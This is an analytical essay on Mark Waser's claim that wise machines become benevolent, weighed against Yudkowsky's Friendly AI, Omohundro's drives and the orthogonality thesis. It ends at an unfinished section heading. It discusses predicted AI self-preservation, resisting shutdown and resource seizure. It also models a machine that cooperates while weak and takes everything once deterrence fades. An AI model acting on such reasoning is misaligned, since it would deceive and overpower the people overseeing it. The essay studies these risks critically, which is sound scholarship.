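# Mark Waser's "rational universal benevolence" and his dispute with Friendly AI

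## Who is Mark Waser, and what was he arguing against?

Mark R. Waser is a software architect who has argued since 2008 that a sufficiently wise machine would treat people well, because cooperation is the best strategy for achieving its own goals. He calls his position "rational universal benevolence" and holds that the same reasoning gives every goal-seeking being a reason to show good will towards all the others. He offered it as a rival to Friendly AI, the American writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's programme for building a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Most AI researchers at the time worked on narrow tasks. The minority who wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can, had started their own conference series, where Waser and Yudkowsky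 both published.

Waser has a degree in artificial intelligence and spent his career building expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, and neural networks, which learn from examples. He wrote on machine ethics from outside academia. He gave his affiliation as a company called Books International on a 2011 paper, the Pharos Group on a 2012 paper, and the Digital Wisdom Institute on *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014).

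### The papers

Nearly all of the argument is in conference papers of three to ten pages. The first was Waser's *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), for a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), a field that models artificial minds on living ones. In it he proposed a single foundation for ethics, which he called an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour, meaning a pattern that intelligent beings tend to settle into from many different starting points. His *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (2010) followed at AGI-10, the third AGI conference, in Lugano. It sketches a machine whose motives range from one unchanging super-goal (the top goal from which its other goals derive) down to reflex-like sensations and emotions.

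Waser published two papers in the summer of 2011. *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence* is a three-page paper in the proceedings of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy, IACAP (2011), which met in Aarhus in July. Its title reverses that of a 2010 paper by Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence*. *Rational Universal Benevolence: Simpler, Safer, and Wiser Than "Friendly AI"*, the fullest statement of his case, followed in August at AGI-11 in Mountain View. The conference volume, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), includes it among the long papers and Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* among the short ones.

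The next year Waser contributed a poster paper to a congress in Birmingham in honour of Alan Turing. In *Safety and Morality Require the Recognition of Self-Improving Machines as Moral/Justice Patients & Agents* (2012), he asked people to treat such machines as both moral patients, who can be wronged, and moral agents, who can be held responsible for their actions.

By then he had also begun to write about how to build AI. At BICA 2011 he argued that AI had stalled because researchers were trying to build intelligence, when they should have been building a "self" that could improve itself until it became intelligent. He returned to the theme at BICA 2012, with a plan for crowd-sourcing a seed AI (an initial machine designed to make itself far more capable), and in 2013 with *Safe/Moral Autopoiesis & Consciousness* in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. The 2014 paper on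 a safe "seed" self, for a spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, continues this work and includes his own short history of the dispute.

### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, to work on safe superintelligence. The institute fears what could happen if a machine can improve its own design, because each improvement may make it better at finding the next one. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from the institute, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use the phrase "intelligence explosion" for the runaway improvement that could follow, and trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. People might then be unable to outwit the machine or switch it off, so its goals would matter a great deal.

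Yudkowsky warned against guessing a machine's aims from human nature. As Waser summarises his argument, the space of possible minds is so large that nobody can reliably predict what a nonhuman intelligence will want. Humans resemble one another because they share an evolutionary history, which also produced whatever kindness they have, but a machine need not share that history. Its designers therefore cannot count on it to care about people unless they have made it care. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence dangerous by default because it could do enormous harm without malice, by pursuing other aims. Waser rejected the premise that the space of possible minds is so large, at least for minds stable enough to last. But in his AGI-11 paper he accepted, as a sensible precaution, the assumption that the machine would be strong enough to impose its decisions on people who resisted.

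Friendly AI was meant to bring this risk as close to zero as possible. Yudkowsky set out an architecture for it in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The machine's sole super-goal, in a phrase Waser quotes more than once, is to "produce human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions", and every other goal exists because it serves that one. A Friendly AI would gather electricity or study chemistry because it expected people to benefit, and it should stop once it no longer expects that.

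A machine that rewrites itself might of course rewrite its super-goal. One remedy would be to lock the goals into a part of the program that the machine cannot touch, and Yudkowsky judged that this would not hold in the long term. He relied on the structure of the goals instead. A machine whose only ultimate aim is Friendliness will assess any change to its own code by that same aim, and a less friendly successor scores badly. The lock is then unnecessary, because the machine has its own reason to leave the goal alone. (Whether the structure would survive a programming error or an attack from outside is one of the things Waser later disputed.)

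This leaves open what Friendliness consists of, a question Yudkowsky (2004) took up in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He presented the text as an update to the part of the theory that describes the objective. He dated it May 2004 and joked that it should hold until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. According to a later note, the insight took two days.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, the programmers do not write down a list of values. They write an "initial dynamic", a procedure by which the machine works out what humanity would want under better conditions and then acts on the answer. Yudkowsky's own summary, which he calls poetic, begins "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". He goes on to imagine people who have become more like the people they wished they were, and who have grown up further together. Each word of the name has a job:

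- *Volition* is something other than a stated preference. A patient may ask for a drug that will in fact make her worse, when what she is after is the one that would cure her.
- *Extrapolated* refers to the correction for missing knowledge, slow thinking and flaws of character, and people's wishes are supposed to govern how the machine makes that correction as well.
- *Coherent* means that the machine goes by the result where people's extrapolated wishes converge, and not where they interfere with one another.

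CEV resembles ideal preference theories in philosophy, which hold that what is good for someone depends on what they would want if they were better informed and had reflected properly. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended such theories as a promising basis for machine ethics. CEV applies the same idea to all of humanity at once and has a machine do the calculation.

Yudkowsky gave seven motives for CEV, which Waser reproduces in his AGI-11 paper to measure both plans against them. Four are protective: to defend humans, their future and their humane nature; to avoid hijacking humankind's destiny; to keep humankind in charge of that destiny; and to spare people an eternity of wishing that the programmers had done something differently. Another is political. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic, which they would have if a handful of programmers could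 write their personal values into the most powerful machine on Earth. The remaining two are to leave room for moral growth and to help people. I think the political motive explains much of why CEV is so indirect, since a fixed moral code would be easier to describe but somebody would have to choose it.

### Omohundro's drives

Yudkowsky held that nobody can foresee a machine's ultimate goals. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued that a fair amount of its behaviour is foreseeable anyway. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) identified tendencies, which he called drives, that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". He gave a ten-minute version of the argument at the first AGI conference, in Memphis in March 2008, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is the quickest introduction to it.

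His example is a robot that plays chess. He predicted that without very careful design, even this robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The prediction doesn't depend on the goal being chess. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the engineers have built it.

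Such a system has a strong reason to improve itself, since a better algorithm helps it at every later moment. It has an equally strong reason to be careful, since a change that subtly shifted its goals would do lasting harm to the goals it has now. So it will study its own workings before changing them, and it will make explicit any goals that its builders left implicit in the code. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a capable machine would try to get around the ban, perhaps by building a second machine to run the forbidden computation, or by adding a modifiable layer of software on top of source code that it never alters.

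The next step uses a concept from economics, the utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how desirable it is. For each action, a rational agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the action with the highest total. An agent that chooses differently can lose resources for nothing. Omohundro imagines somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He will keep driving in a circle, using up time and fuel, and never end up better off by his own standards. Competitors exploit such mistakes when they find them, both in markets and in natural selection. A machine that can inspect its own code could look for these mistakes in advance, and Omohundro expected it to remove them unless the repair took too many resources.

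The more worrying drives follow from there. A machine will guard its utility function, because a later version with different values would work against its present ones. An agent that loves books, for example, has every reason to refuse an arsonist's suggestion that it start burning them. A chess-playing robot will protect itself, because it can't win games once it is switched off. It will also acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and the goal of winning at chess gives it no reason to care whether anyone gets hurt.

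Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule about guarding one's values. One of them, which he credited to Shulman, later a critic of Waser, bears on Waser's case. In a conflict, an agent may gain by giving itself a real desire to retaliate, even when retaliating harms the agent itself, and letting its opponents see that desire, because this makes its threats credible. The reactions of others thus give a machine a reason to change what it values. Waser's whole argument depends on reactions of this kind, though he was thinking more of cooperation than of deterrence.

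Waser presents Omohundro as contradicting Yudkowsky on whether an AI's behavior can be predicted. I think their views are mostly compatible, because Yudkowsky is uncertain about an AI's final goals, while Omohundro predicts the sub-goals that nearly any final goal would produce. Together, their views make the default outcome look worse, because a machine whose purpose nobody can foresee will still predictably defend itself and compete for resources.

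Waser replied to the Memphis talk eight months later, in his 2008 paper. He questioned whether wanting resources leads to taking them without regard for anyone else, but he did not reject Omohundro's drives themselves. He cited humans as evidence that creatures with enough foresight learn to do otherwise. In his 2011 Aarhus paper, he claimed that benevolence is itself one of these drives and will be present unless something counteracts it.

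Fox and his fellow editors explained the difference between the camps most clearly in *Benevolence*, a 2012 wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. They granted that cooperation is useful for many purposes, so benevolence may arise in a machine even if nobody specifies it. But they held that a good outcome requires benevolence as a terminal value, something the machine seeks for its own sake. Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute therefore wanted to specify the right goal before the machine became powerful and to protect it through every later change. Waser expected reason and the advantages of cooperation to lead the machine to that goal.

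## Why would a wise machine be benevolent?

Waser starts from two modest facts: a machine will want something, and it will not be alone in the world. Set out as premises, the argument he made in 2008 and went on refining runs like this:

1. Any agent, meaning anything that acts to bring something about, has goals.
2. Other agents can help it reach those goals, or hinder it.
3. Cooperating with them therefore serves almost any goal.
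4. Ethics is what makes cooperation possible.
5. An agent that sees far enough ahead will therefore be ethical.

He gave a shorter version in his LessWrong comments, which survive under the heading *SIAI, Yudkowsky, Friendly AI, CEV, and Morality*. He argued that having goals is good for survival, cooperating is good for goals, and morality appears to be about promoting cooperation. He thought that calling something objectively good or bad makes no sense until somebody says what it is good for. His own answer was goals, so he judged an action by its effect on cooperation. According to the 2008 paper, people's moral codes conflict because each has only partly evolved and its holders have universalised it wrongly.

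Waser saw bad behaviour as a kind of miscalculation. Omohundro had predicted machines that would pursue resources like sociopaths. Waser replied that any intelligence with adequate foresight is "guaranteed to realize" that such conduct works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2009), he likewise held that humans are basically moral and that their lapses come from shortcomings in foresight and intelligence. He made his strongest claim on the forum, where he argued that no mind can get past a certain level of intelligence without empathy, because lacking it would do the mind too much harm.

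Waser's argument relies on a step from cooperation to ethics that is hard to defend. A smuggling ring needs trust and fair dealing among its members, but it can still harm everyone outside it. Cooperation gives an agent a reason to treat well those whose help it needs or whose opposition it fears, and universal benevolence follows only if that group includes everyone. Waser wanted it to include everyone, and in a LessWrong post, *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, he tried to remove every distinction between "us" and "them". He cited evolution and history as evidence that cooperation and ethics are "stable attractors" while submission to slavery is not.

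The human record is real evidence, but it comes from creatures of roughly equal strength who cannot live alone. Waser himself cites the primatologist Frans de Waal's point that group life is a survival strategy for humans, not an option. A machine able to run its own power stations and factories might not need a group to survive. The record also includes corporations, which Waser described as powerful superhuman entities with the single goal of making money. He thought they were a greater and more immediate danger than unfriendly AI. Yet corporations depend on staff and customers, so by his argument they should be among the first to learn benevolence.

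Waser also changed his account of why people behave well. By 2014 he was writing that a moral sense restrains people, often against their rational judgment. Most people restrain themselves even when nobody would punish them. This account is plausible, but it weakens the use of humans as proof that foresight leads to ethics, since a machine could have foresight without a moral sense.

### A game that one player can end

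The 2011 paper *Rational Universal Benevolence* claims support from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The example below, which is not Waser's, uses the standard model of the problem, the prisoner's dilemma.

In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, which means gaining at the expense of a cooperating partner. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, because the defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

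Now let the game go on for ever, and let each player answer one defection with permanent defection. Write *d* for how much the next round counts compared with this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The totals are then:

- Cooperating throughout: 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)
- Defecting now and facing retaliation ever after: 5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. So if the next round counts at least half as much as this one, two purely selfish players have no reason to defect. This is a simple version of Waser's argument, but *d* measures how much a player cares about the future, not how well it can predict it. A player with a *d* of 0.3 would defect even if it foresaw the retaliation exactly.

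Suppose next that the stronger player can remove the weaker one and take 5 points in every round from then on. Removing the weaker player is worth 5/(1 − *d*), against 3/(1 − *d*) for cooperating, so it is the better choice at every value of *d*. A far-sighted machine would have more reason to do it than a short-sighted one, because the gap grows from 4 points when *d* is 0.5 to 20 when *d* is 0.9.

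Waser's critics attacked this weakness. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, denied that an agent's self-interest would reliably protect people. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, a blogger's account of a talk by Fox, explains that an agent is benevolent for gain only when others can monitor, punish and reward it, and people may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence. Waser reduced the objection to a question about an AI so powerful that "puny humans can't threaten it". More recently, *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applied the objection to bargains. A superintelligence would probably not value promise-keeping for its own sake, and nobody could punish it for breaking its word.

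One answer, which Waser gave himself, is that the machine faces more than one opponent. His villagers are a crowd, and he thought a rational community should punish anyone who behaves unethically, if only by withholding help. Suppose that in the game an attempt to seize everything fails with probability *p*, and that after a failure the community destroys the machine, leaving it with 0 for ever. Seizing is then worth 5(1 − *p*) a round on average, so the machine should hold back if *p* is above 0.4. This would deter a machine of middling strength. But a machine that expects to grow stronger can cooperate while *p* is high and seize everything once it has fallen, and until then an observer would see only good behaviour.

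A machine might also be benevolent because it is unsure who is stronger, an argument that belongs more to Alexey Turchin than to Waser. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) tells an unfriendly machine that it may be living in a simulation built to test its benevolence, and that it should therefore act as if an invisible peer were always watching. His case rests on asking for little. He reckons a machine could look after humanity with a millionth of its resources, which for a machine that commanded a galaxy would still be the energy of 100,000 stars. In the game, if restraint means giving up only a millionth of the 5 points, it is worthwhile once *p* exceeds one in a million. Turchin acknowledges that a machine may ignore dangers that improbable, though he thinks the chance of being in a simulation is far from small. He estimates that publishing his message improves humanity's chances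 by about one per cent.

Waser also argued that diverse partners are valuable, which is a better answer because it holds even if no one can threaten the machine. Drawing on the social scientist Scott Page's work on diverse groups, he claimed that many different minds do better than a single immense one, and that this will "eventually" make sociability a stronger drive than sociopathy. If he is right, the payoffs above are wrong. Working with others would bring in more than 5 points a round, so a machine would lose points by removing them.

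But a machine could need diverse partners without needing human ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making AGI safe, point out that the argument from trade assumes the machine lacks the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner. They borrow an example from the economist Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. There was always a wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. Fox had also used horses in his talk, and Cannon objected that the animal rights movement has been gaining influence, which suggests that people can grow kinder to animals they do not need. That is true and supports an argument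 from sympathy, but it does little for an argument from self-interest, since the horses had nothing new to offer.

### Intelligence and wisdom

Fox and Shulman considered two other ways in which intelligence might lead to good behaviour. A machine might acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged all the routes insufficient or unlikely unless somebody deliberately designs for them. In his talk, Fox argued that a machine pursuing a simple goal could use up the things people value. A complicated goal is no safer, because humans can survive in only a narrow range of the possible arrangements of the universe's atoms.

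In his reply, *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence*, Waser traced the disagreement to their definition of intelligence as only the power to achieve a goal that comes from outside. He conceded that imposing an evil goal on such a machine will stop it from being benevolent. He used "wisdom" to mean the choice of goal. A wise agent, in this sense, adopts the goal of fulfilling as many goals as possible, and he argued that such an agent becomes more benevolent as its intelligence grows.

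This argument differs from the one about pitchforks. Foresight is a skill at choosing means, so it is useful to any agent that wants to succeed. Wisdom as Waser defines it is a choice of ends, and whether it leads to benevolence depends on whose goals the wise agent sets out to fulfil. If the goals are its own, it is benevolent only so far as cooperation helps it achieve them, and the game above applies unchanged. If they are everybody's, benevolence follows, but only because the definition already contains it. In his LessWrong post, Waser asks for the second reading, with one's own goals and those of others counting equally. A machine that wants only to win at chess has no evident reason to become wise in that way. It would have to give up that goal, and Omohundro expected such a machine to resist doing so.

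Waser had similarly proposed, in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, widening the definition of intelligence to include the desire to live and work together in an inclusive community. He wrote that there would then be no existential risk to humans. The new definition is a sensible target for engineers, but adopting it does not make the machines that fall outside it any less dangerous.

The general argument against Waser is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012. By intelligence he meant something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill does not favor one end over another. Stuart Armstrong defended a somewhat narrower version the next year in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He argued first that superintelligent agents with essentially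 arbitrary goals could exist, then that people able to build a human-level AI could give it any of a very wide range of goals, and finally that the same holds for any superintelligence they might produce, directly or through other machines.

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and be moved by them to act. Dung rejects this kind of argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* and expects that a superintelligence with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good it was at moral judgement.

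Waser encountered an early form of the thesis on LessWrong, where somebody had called it an obvious truth about the space of possible minds. He thought it was neither obvious nor true, and asked whether that space also contains every combination of intelligence and rationality, or of intelligence and effectiveness. The question is fair, because those traits plainly don't vary independently. But Bostrom's definition of intelligence already includes effectiveness. To make the same case for empathy, Waser has to show that a mind without it would be ineffective, which requires the argument about cooperation to hold even for a mind that can overpower everyone else.

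### Impossible, unlikely or mistaken

Waser might mean that an unbenevolent superintelligence cannot exist, that people are unlikely to build one, or that it would be mistaken by its own standards. His writing does not separate these claims, and the evidence bears on each differently.

In his remark about empathy, Waser comes close to saying that a wise machine without benevolence cannot exist. Bostrom and Armstrong deny this, and Waser concedes their point when he allows that evil goals could be imposed on a machine.

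Orthogonality does not settle whether the machines people actually build are likely to be benevolent. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that the thesis is logically possible but calls it almost certainly wrong as a prediction about superintelligence descended from language models, because such systems will carry the deep structure of human values. This is a stronger argument than any Waser had in 2008, because it appeals to how the machines come about as well as to what would be in their interest. Dung leans the other way, offering tentative reasons to think orthogonality would hold for a superintelligence made by methods close to today's, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

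The five premises support only the claim that the machine would be making a mistake. Cannon makes this point by asking whether a machine that destroyed the conditions for playing chess in order to win at chess would count as superintelligent. The claim holds where others can retaliate or where nobody could replace them, but it fails in the game where one player can take everything. Even where it holds, it is little comfort if the machine's mistake kills its victims. One commenter on the *3 Goals* post doubted that an AI's problem would be short-sightedness, and warned that some ways of destroying humanity come from taking too long a view.

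Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, two AGI researchers, conflated these claims in a 2012 article on biasing AGI towards friendliness. They wrote that Waser had argued in 2008 that Friendly AI is "essentially inevitable", because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. His word "guaranteed" gives their reading some support, at least for minds with enough foresight. But in the 2008 paper Waser also warns that intelligent machines threaten human freedom and existence unless people take adequate precautions, and says that people will have to teach them to be nice and explain why they should be. In 2014 he added that an insufficiently evolved intelligence with poorly designed motives "could easily be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem". He thought minds would become benevolent if they developed far enough, but not that every machine would get there or that people would be safe in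 the meantime. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly say that a group of writers who expect intelligence to bring morality still regard the risk as worth worrying about.

### Language models in social dilemmas

If better reasoning by itself led to cooperation, language models that reason at length before answering might cooperate more. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). In their public goods game, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pool, which the experimenters double and divide equally among all players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but with more than two players, each gets back only part of its own contribution. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, contributed 96% of the time, while OpenAI's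 reasoning model o1 contributed 20% of the time. Prompting GPT-4o to work through five or six reasoning steps before choosing cut its cooperation nearly in half.

The prisoner's dilemma predicts this in a single round, and Waser could accept it, since his argument depends on there being a future. Repeated play is a fairer test, and in it Li and Shirado found that groups with more reasoning models earned less in total. The extra reasoning therefore did not lead the models to the cooperation that would have benefited them all.

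*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, tested a situation even closer to that of Waser's villagers. Models played a public goods game over many rounds and could choose to join an institution whose members spend their own points to reward contributors or punish free-riders. Some conventional models reached high levels of cooperation and sustained them, but reasoning models such as o1 struggled to cooperate even with the institution available.

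These results are evidence against any simple rule that more thinking makes a machine more cooperative. They are weaker evidence against Waser's claim about wisdom, because OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, the stakes were points in a short game, and the models' behaviour may have come more from their training than from any view of their long-term interests. However, the players were evenly matched, which is the condition most favourable to Waser's argument, and the models that reasoned more still cooperated less.

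## What goal would the machine be given, and what would hold it to that goal?

Waser expected minds to become benevolent if they developed far enough. To guide their behaviour until then, he proposed a hierarchy of motives in his AGI-10 paper, from an unchanging super-goal that is "optimal for all (including the machines themselves)" down to reflexes. The lowest level includes sensations, emotions, "attentional effects" and other biases that push the machine towards acceptable behaviour. He based the arrangement on humans and simpler animals. The paper is a six-page sketch, and his talk was scheduled for a session called "Visions & Ideas".

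The lower layers are meant to keep behaviour reasonably correct despite uncertainty, immaturity, error, malfunction and sabotage. In most of these cases the machine has the right goal but still does the wrong thing. A young machine may not know enough to see what its goal requires, and a mature one may miscalculate. Animals face the same difficulty. A toddler, for example, pulls its hand off a hot stove without knowing why burns are harmful. *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System* (Morgan J. Waser, 2014) traces human reflexes, desires and goals to evolutionary pressure to meet instrumental sub-goals, which are intermediate aims that help a creature get almost anything else it wants. On this view, a reflex serves a goal that the creature may be unable to work out by reasoning.

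To illustrate the layers, suppose a machine runs a town's reservoir in a dry summer, and the farmers downstream need more water than the reservoir holds.

1. **Super-goal.** The machine looks for an outcome that is good for everyone involved.
2. **Derived goals.** It therefore wants to use water efficiently and to keep the trust of the people it works with.
3. **Planning.** It finds that draining a nearby lake would cover the shortfall. Its records show that nobody has fished there for years, but the records are wrong.
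4. **Attention.** A built-in bias makes it look again at any plan that takes something from people it has not consulted.
5. **Emotion.** Something like guilt lowers the plan's appeal, so a modest calculated gain no longer justifies it. The machine asks the villagers by the lake, learns of its mistake and drops the plan.
6. **Reflex.** On another day, a camera shows a child in the outflow channel. The machine shuts the gate before it has calculated anything.

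The lower layers catch the mistake here because they don't depend on the faulty records. Sabotage is harder to guard against, since an attacker who can falsify the records may also be able to switch off the guilt. Several layers are safer than one only if a fault or an attack can affect some of them without affecting the others.

### From maximising goals to limiting selfishness

"Optimal for all" is too vague to program. In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, written in the spirit of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, Waser tried to be more definite:

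1. Do not be selfish.
2. Do not be short-sighted or "over-optimize".
3. "Maximize the progress towards and fulfillment of all conscious and willed goals", giving equal weight to their number and their diversity, and to one's own goals and those of others.

He argued that CEV would converge on much the same thing. As he reconstructed it, people begin with "I want what I want", recognise that they depend on a community, and resolve to be ethical in order to get help and avoid interference. He thought that these three goals, placed in the goal architecture from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, would produce a Friendly AI. His derivation of the first goal is odd, because it starts from each person's wish to get what they want and ends in a ban on selfishness.

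The LessWrong readers disliked the wording more than the aim. One called the post too confused for a human to follow and "much too confused to program an AI with". Another explained that "selfish" has a natural meaning for humans because they balance a basic set of self-centred goals against others, such as improving their community, but a machine need not have any self-centred goals. The commenter asked whether an AI would be selfish if it made its creator happy at the expense of other people, or made humanity happy at the expense of other animals. A programmer would have to decide these cases, because the word "selfish" does not settle them.

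The longest argument was about Waser's advice against over-optimising. The first critic could not see how it differed from failing to improve things that ought to be improved. Waser replied that, in his experience, simulations can run normally for a long time and then shoot off to extreme values because somebody left out a minor detail. He also gave the example of a person who pursues money at the expense of happiness. A reader answered that such a person's problem is pursuing the wrong thing, not being too good at earning money, and that an AI following Waser's advice would waste some of its money to avoid having too much, rather than put more effort into happiness.

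After several attempts at rewording, a commenter pointed out that a machine with a single top-level goal needs no warning about its sub-goals. "Optimize the top-level goal" is simpler and specifies what the machine should do instead of what it should avoid. Waser accepted this as "clear, concise, and helpful" and apologised to the commenter for his earlier behaviour, but he made no similar concession about selfishness.

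Waser may have conceded too much. The commenter's point holds if the top-level goal is right, but the simulations were examples of what happens when it is slightly wrong. If a goal leaves out something that matters, a machine that pursues it harder will sacrifice more of whatever is missing. A warning against extremes could therefore be useful to designers who doubt that they have written the goal correctly. To work as a rule for a machine, it would still need a measure of how much optimising is too much, and Waser gave none. It is also hard to reconcile with the third goal, which begins with "maximize".

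That third goal shows why the worry was reasonable. A machine that counts fulfilled goals could raise the count by creating millions of simple beings, each with a different, easily satisfied wish. Diversity doesn't prevent this, because the wishes can differ in trivial ways. Giving everyone equal weight makes the problem worse, because existing humans would soon be a small minority.

By 2014 Waser had adopted a definition of morality from the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt: "to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". This definition rules out some actions and leaves the machine free to choose among the rest, whereas a goal to be maximised would require it always to take the action that best serves the goal, so its work would never be finished. The machine has to keep its own selfishness within bounds but can otherwise pursue its own projects, and it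 has no reason to fill the world with satisfied beings.

Waser did not give up on consequences. He held that they are what ultimately matters, but that nobody can predict them reliably, so rules must often take over. His proposed method combines the two. It starts from seven sub-goals that he regards as the source of human values:

- self-improvement
- rationality and integrity
- preventing fraud and "counterfeit utility"
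- survival
- efficiency in getting and using resources
- community
- reproduction

The machine would score an action by its effect on other individuals' pursuit of these. By averaging the scores over many occasions, it could give a type of action, such as lying, a general score that holds other things being equal. It could then use that score to judge whether such an action is likely to be acceptable as a means to some result.

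A standing score of this kind works like a rule of thumb, so the machine doesn't have to predict every consequence of every lie. But Waser also wrote that there must be "unbreakable rules", and a score doesn't provide one if a good enough result can outweigh it. He would need to say which actions the machine may weigh against their results and which it may never take.

### Is human value simple?

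Yudkowsky thought that no wording as short as these could capture what matters to people. In *Value is Fragile* he argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are roughly the standards by which people judge and revise their morals.) He expected that without this inheritance there would be no civilisation that anyone could find valuable, rather than merely a strange one.

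LessWrong's *Complexity of value* separates two claims in this position. The first is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that could generate them would be long, so they can't be compressed into a few simple rules. The second is that they are fragile. Losing even a small part could lead to a result most people would find unacceptable, just as dialling only nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. For example, a machine that respected every human value except novelty might give each person a single best experience, repeated forever.

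Waser held the opposite view, that value is simple and robust. He made his best case for simplicity in a LessWrong thread about an essay by Ben Goertzel (2010), who had called human values complex, fuzzy and ever-shifting. Waser compared them to the Mandelbrot set, a famously intricate shape that comes from a one-line formula. To test whether a number *c* belongs to the set, start from zero and repeatedly square the current number and add *c*:

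*z* → *z*² + *c*

If the results stay within bounds for ever, *c* is in the set. For example, −1 is in the set because the results alternate between −1 and 0, but 1 is not, because they run 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing without limit. A viewer who moved around the picture and was prone to colour illusions would give reports that looked hopelessly complicated, even though they came from two simple formulae, one for the set and one for the viewer's movement. Waser suggested that ethics might likewise have a few simple laws, or only one, that appear complicated to biased people in a messy world. His evidence was that people can understand ethical demands at all. He also complained that Yudkowsky had given no rational argument that the core of Friendliness is complex.

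The analogy shows that something that looks intricate can have a simple source, but mathematically, most intricate things do not. For strings of any given length, programs more than ten bits shorter than the string can generate fewer than one in a thousand of them, because there are too few such programs. Human values are hardly a random string, so this does not refute Waser. It does mean that anyone who believes in a short formula for them should be able to produce it and show that the familiar values follow.

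Waser's formula was cooperation, but the comparison with the Mandelbrot set fails because a simple explanation of where values came from need not reproduce the values, as the set's formula reproduces the whole picture. Natural selection is a fairly simple process that favoured whatever helped genes to spread, yet spreading their genes is not what people want most. They want friendship, music, food, revenge and many other things. LessWrong cites this history as a reason not to expect human values to be simple. Similarly, even if morality evolved because it promotes cooperation, people may still care about fairness or kindness when no cooperation is at stake.

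But Waser's later rule can survive much of this objection. A machine that has to maximise human well-being needs an account of well-being that includes novelty, or it will leave novelty out, whereas one that only has to avoid trampling on others can leave them to look for novelty themselves. Traffic law, similarly, is much shorter than a description of everywhere people want to go. Waser could therefore be right that the rules for living together are fairly simple, even if Yudkowsky is right that human values are complex. However, a machine that only stays out of the way is of little use to people who want it to cure diseases or protect them from more aggressive machines.

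Even a limit on conduct needs its terms defined. The definition of "cooperation" has to exclude smuggling rings. The designers would also have to decide whether a machine that buys itself a second power supply is being selfish or taking reasonable care of equipment that a hospital relies on. "Community" is harder to define, because if a machine makes a thousand copies of itself, somebody must decide whether the copies count as a thousand members, and whether the animals and future generations they affect count at all. Waser's scoring method already needs seven quantities for each person affected, and weights to compare them. He saw it as an advantage that the method could explain why political groups disagree about morality, but that disagreement also means the designers would have to choose whose weights to use.

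*The genie knows, but doesn't care*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the phrase "working as intended" is simple but what it refers to is "monstrously complex", because it includes the programmers' unstated preferences as well as their stated design. Today's language models have made one part of the problem easier, since they can usually apply a word like "selfish" to a new case without being given a definition. The rule can then stay short because the detail is in what the model has learned from human writing. But a machine that understands the word perfectly may still not care about it. The essay makes this argument too, and it is why Waser needed something to hold the machine to its rule.

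### A self with feelings it cannot edit

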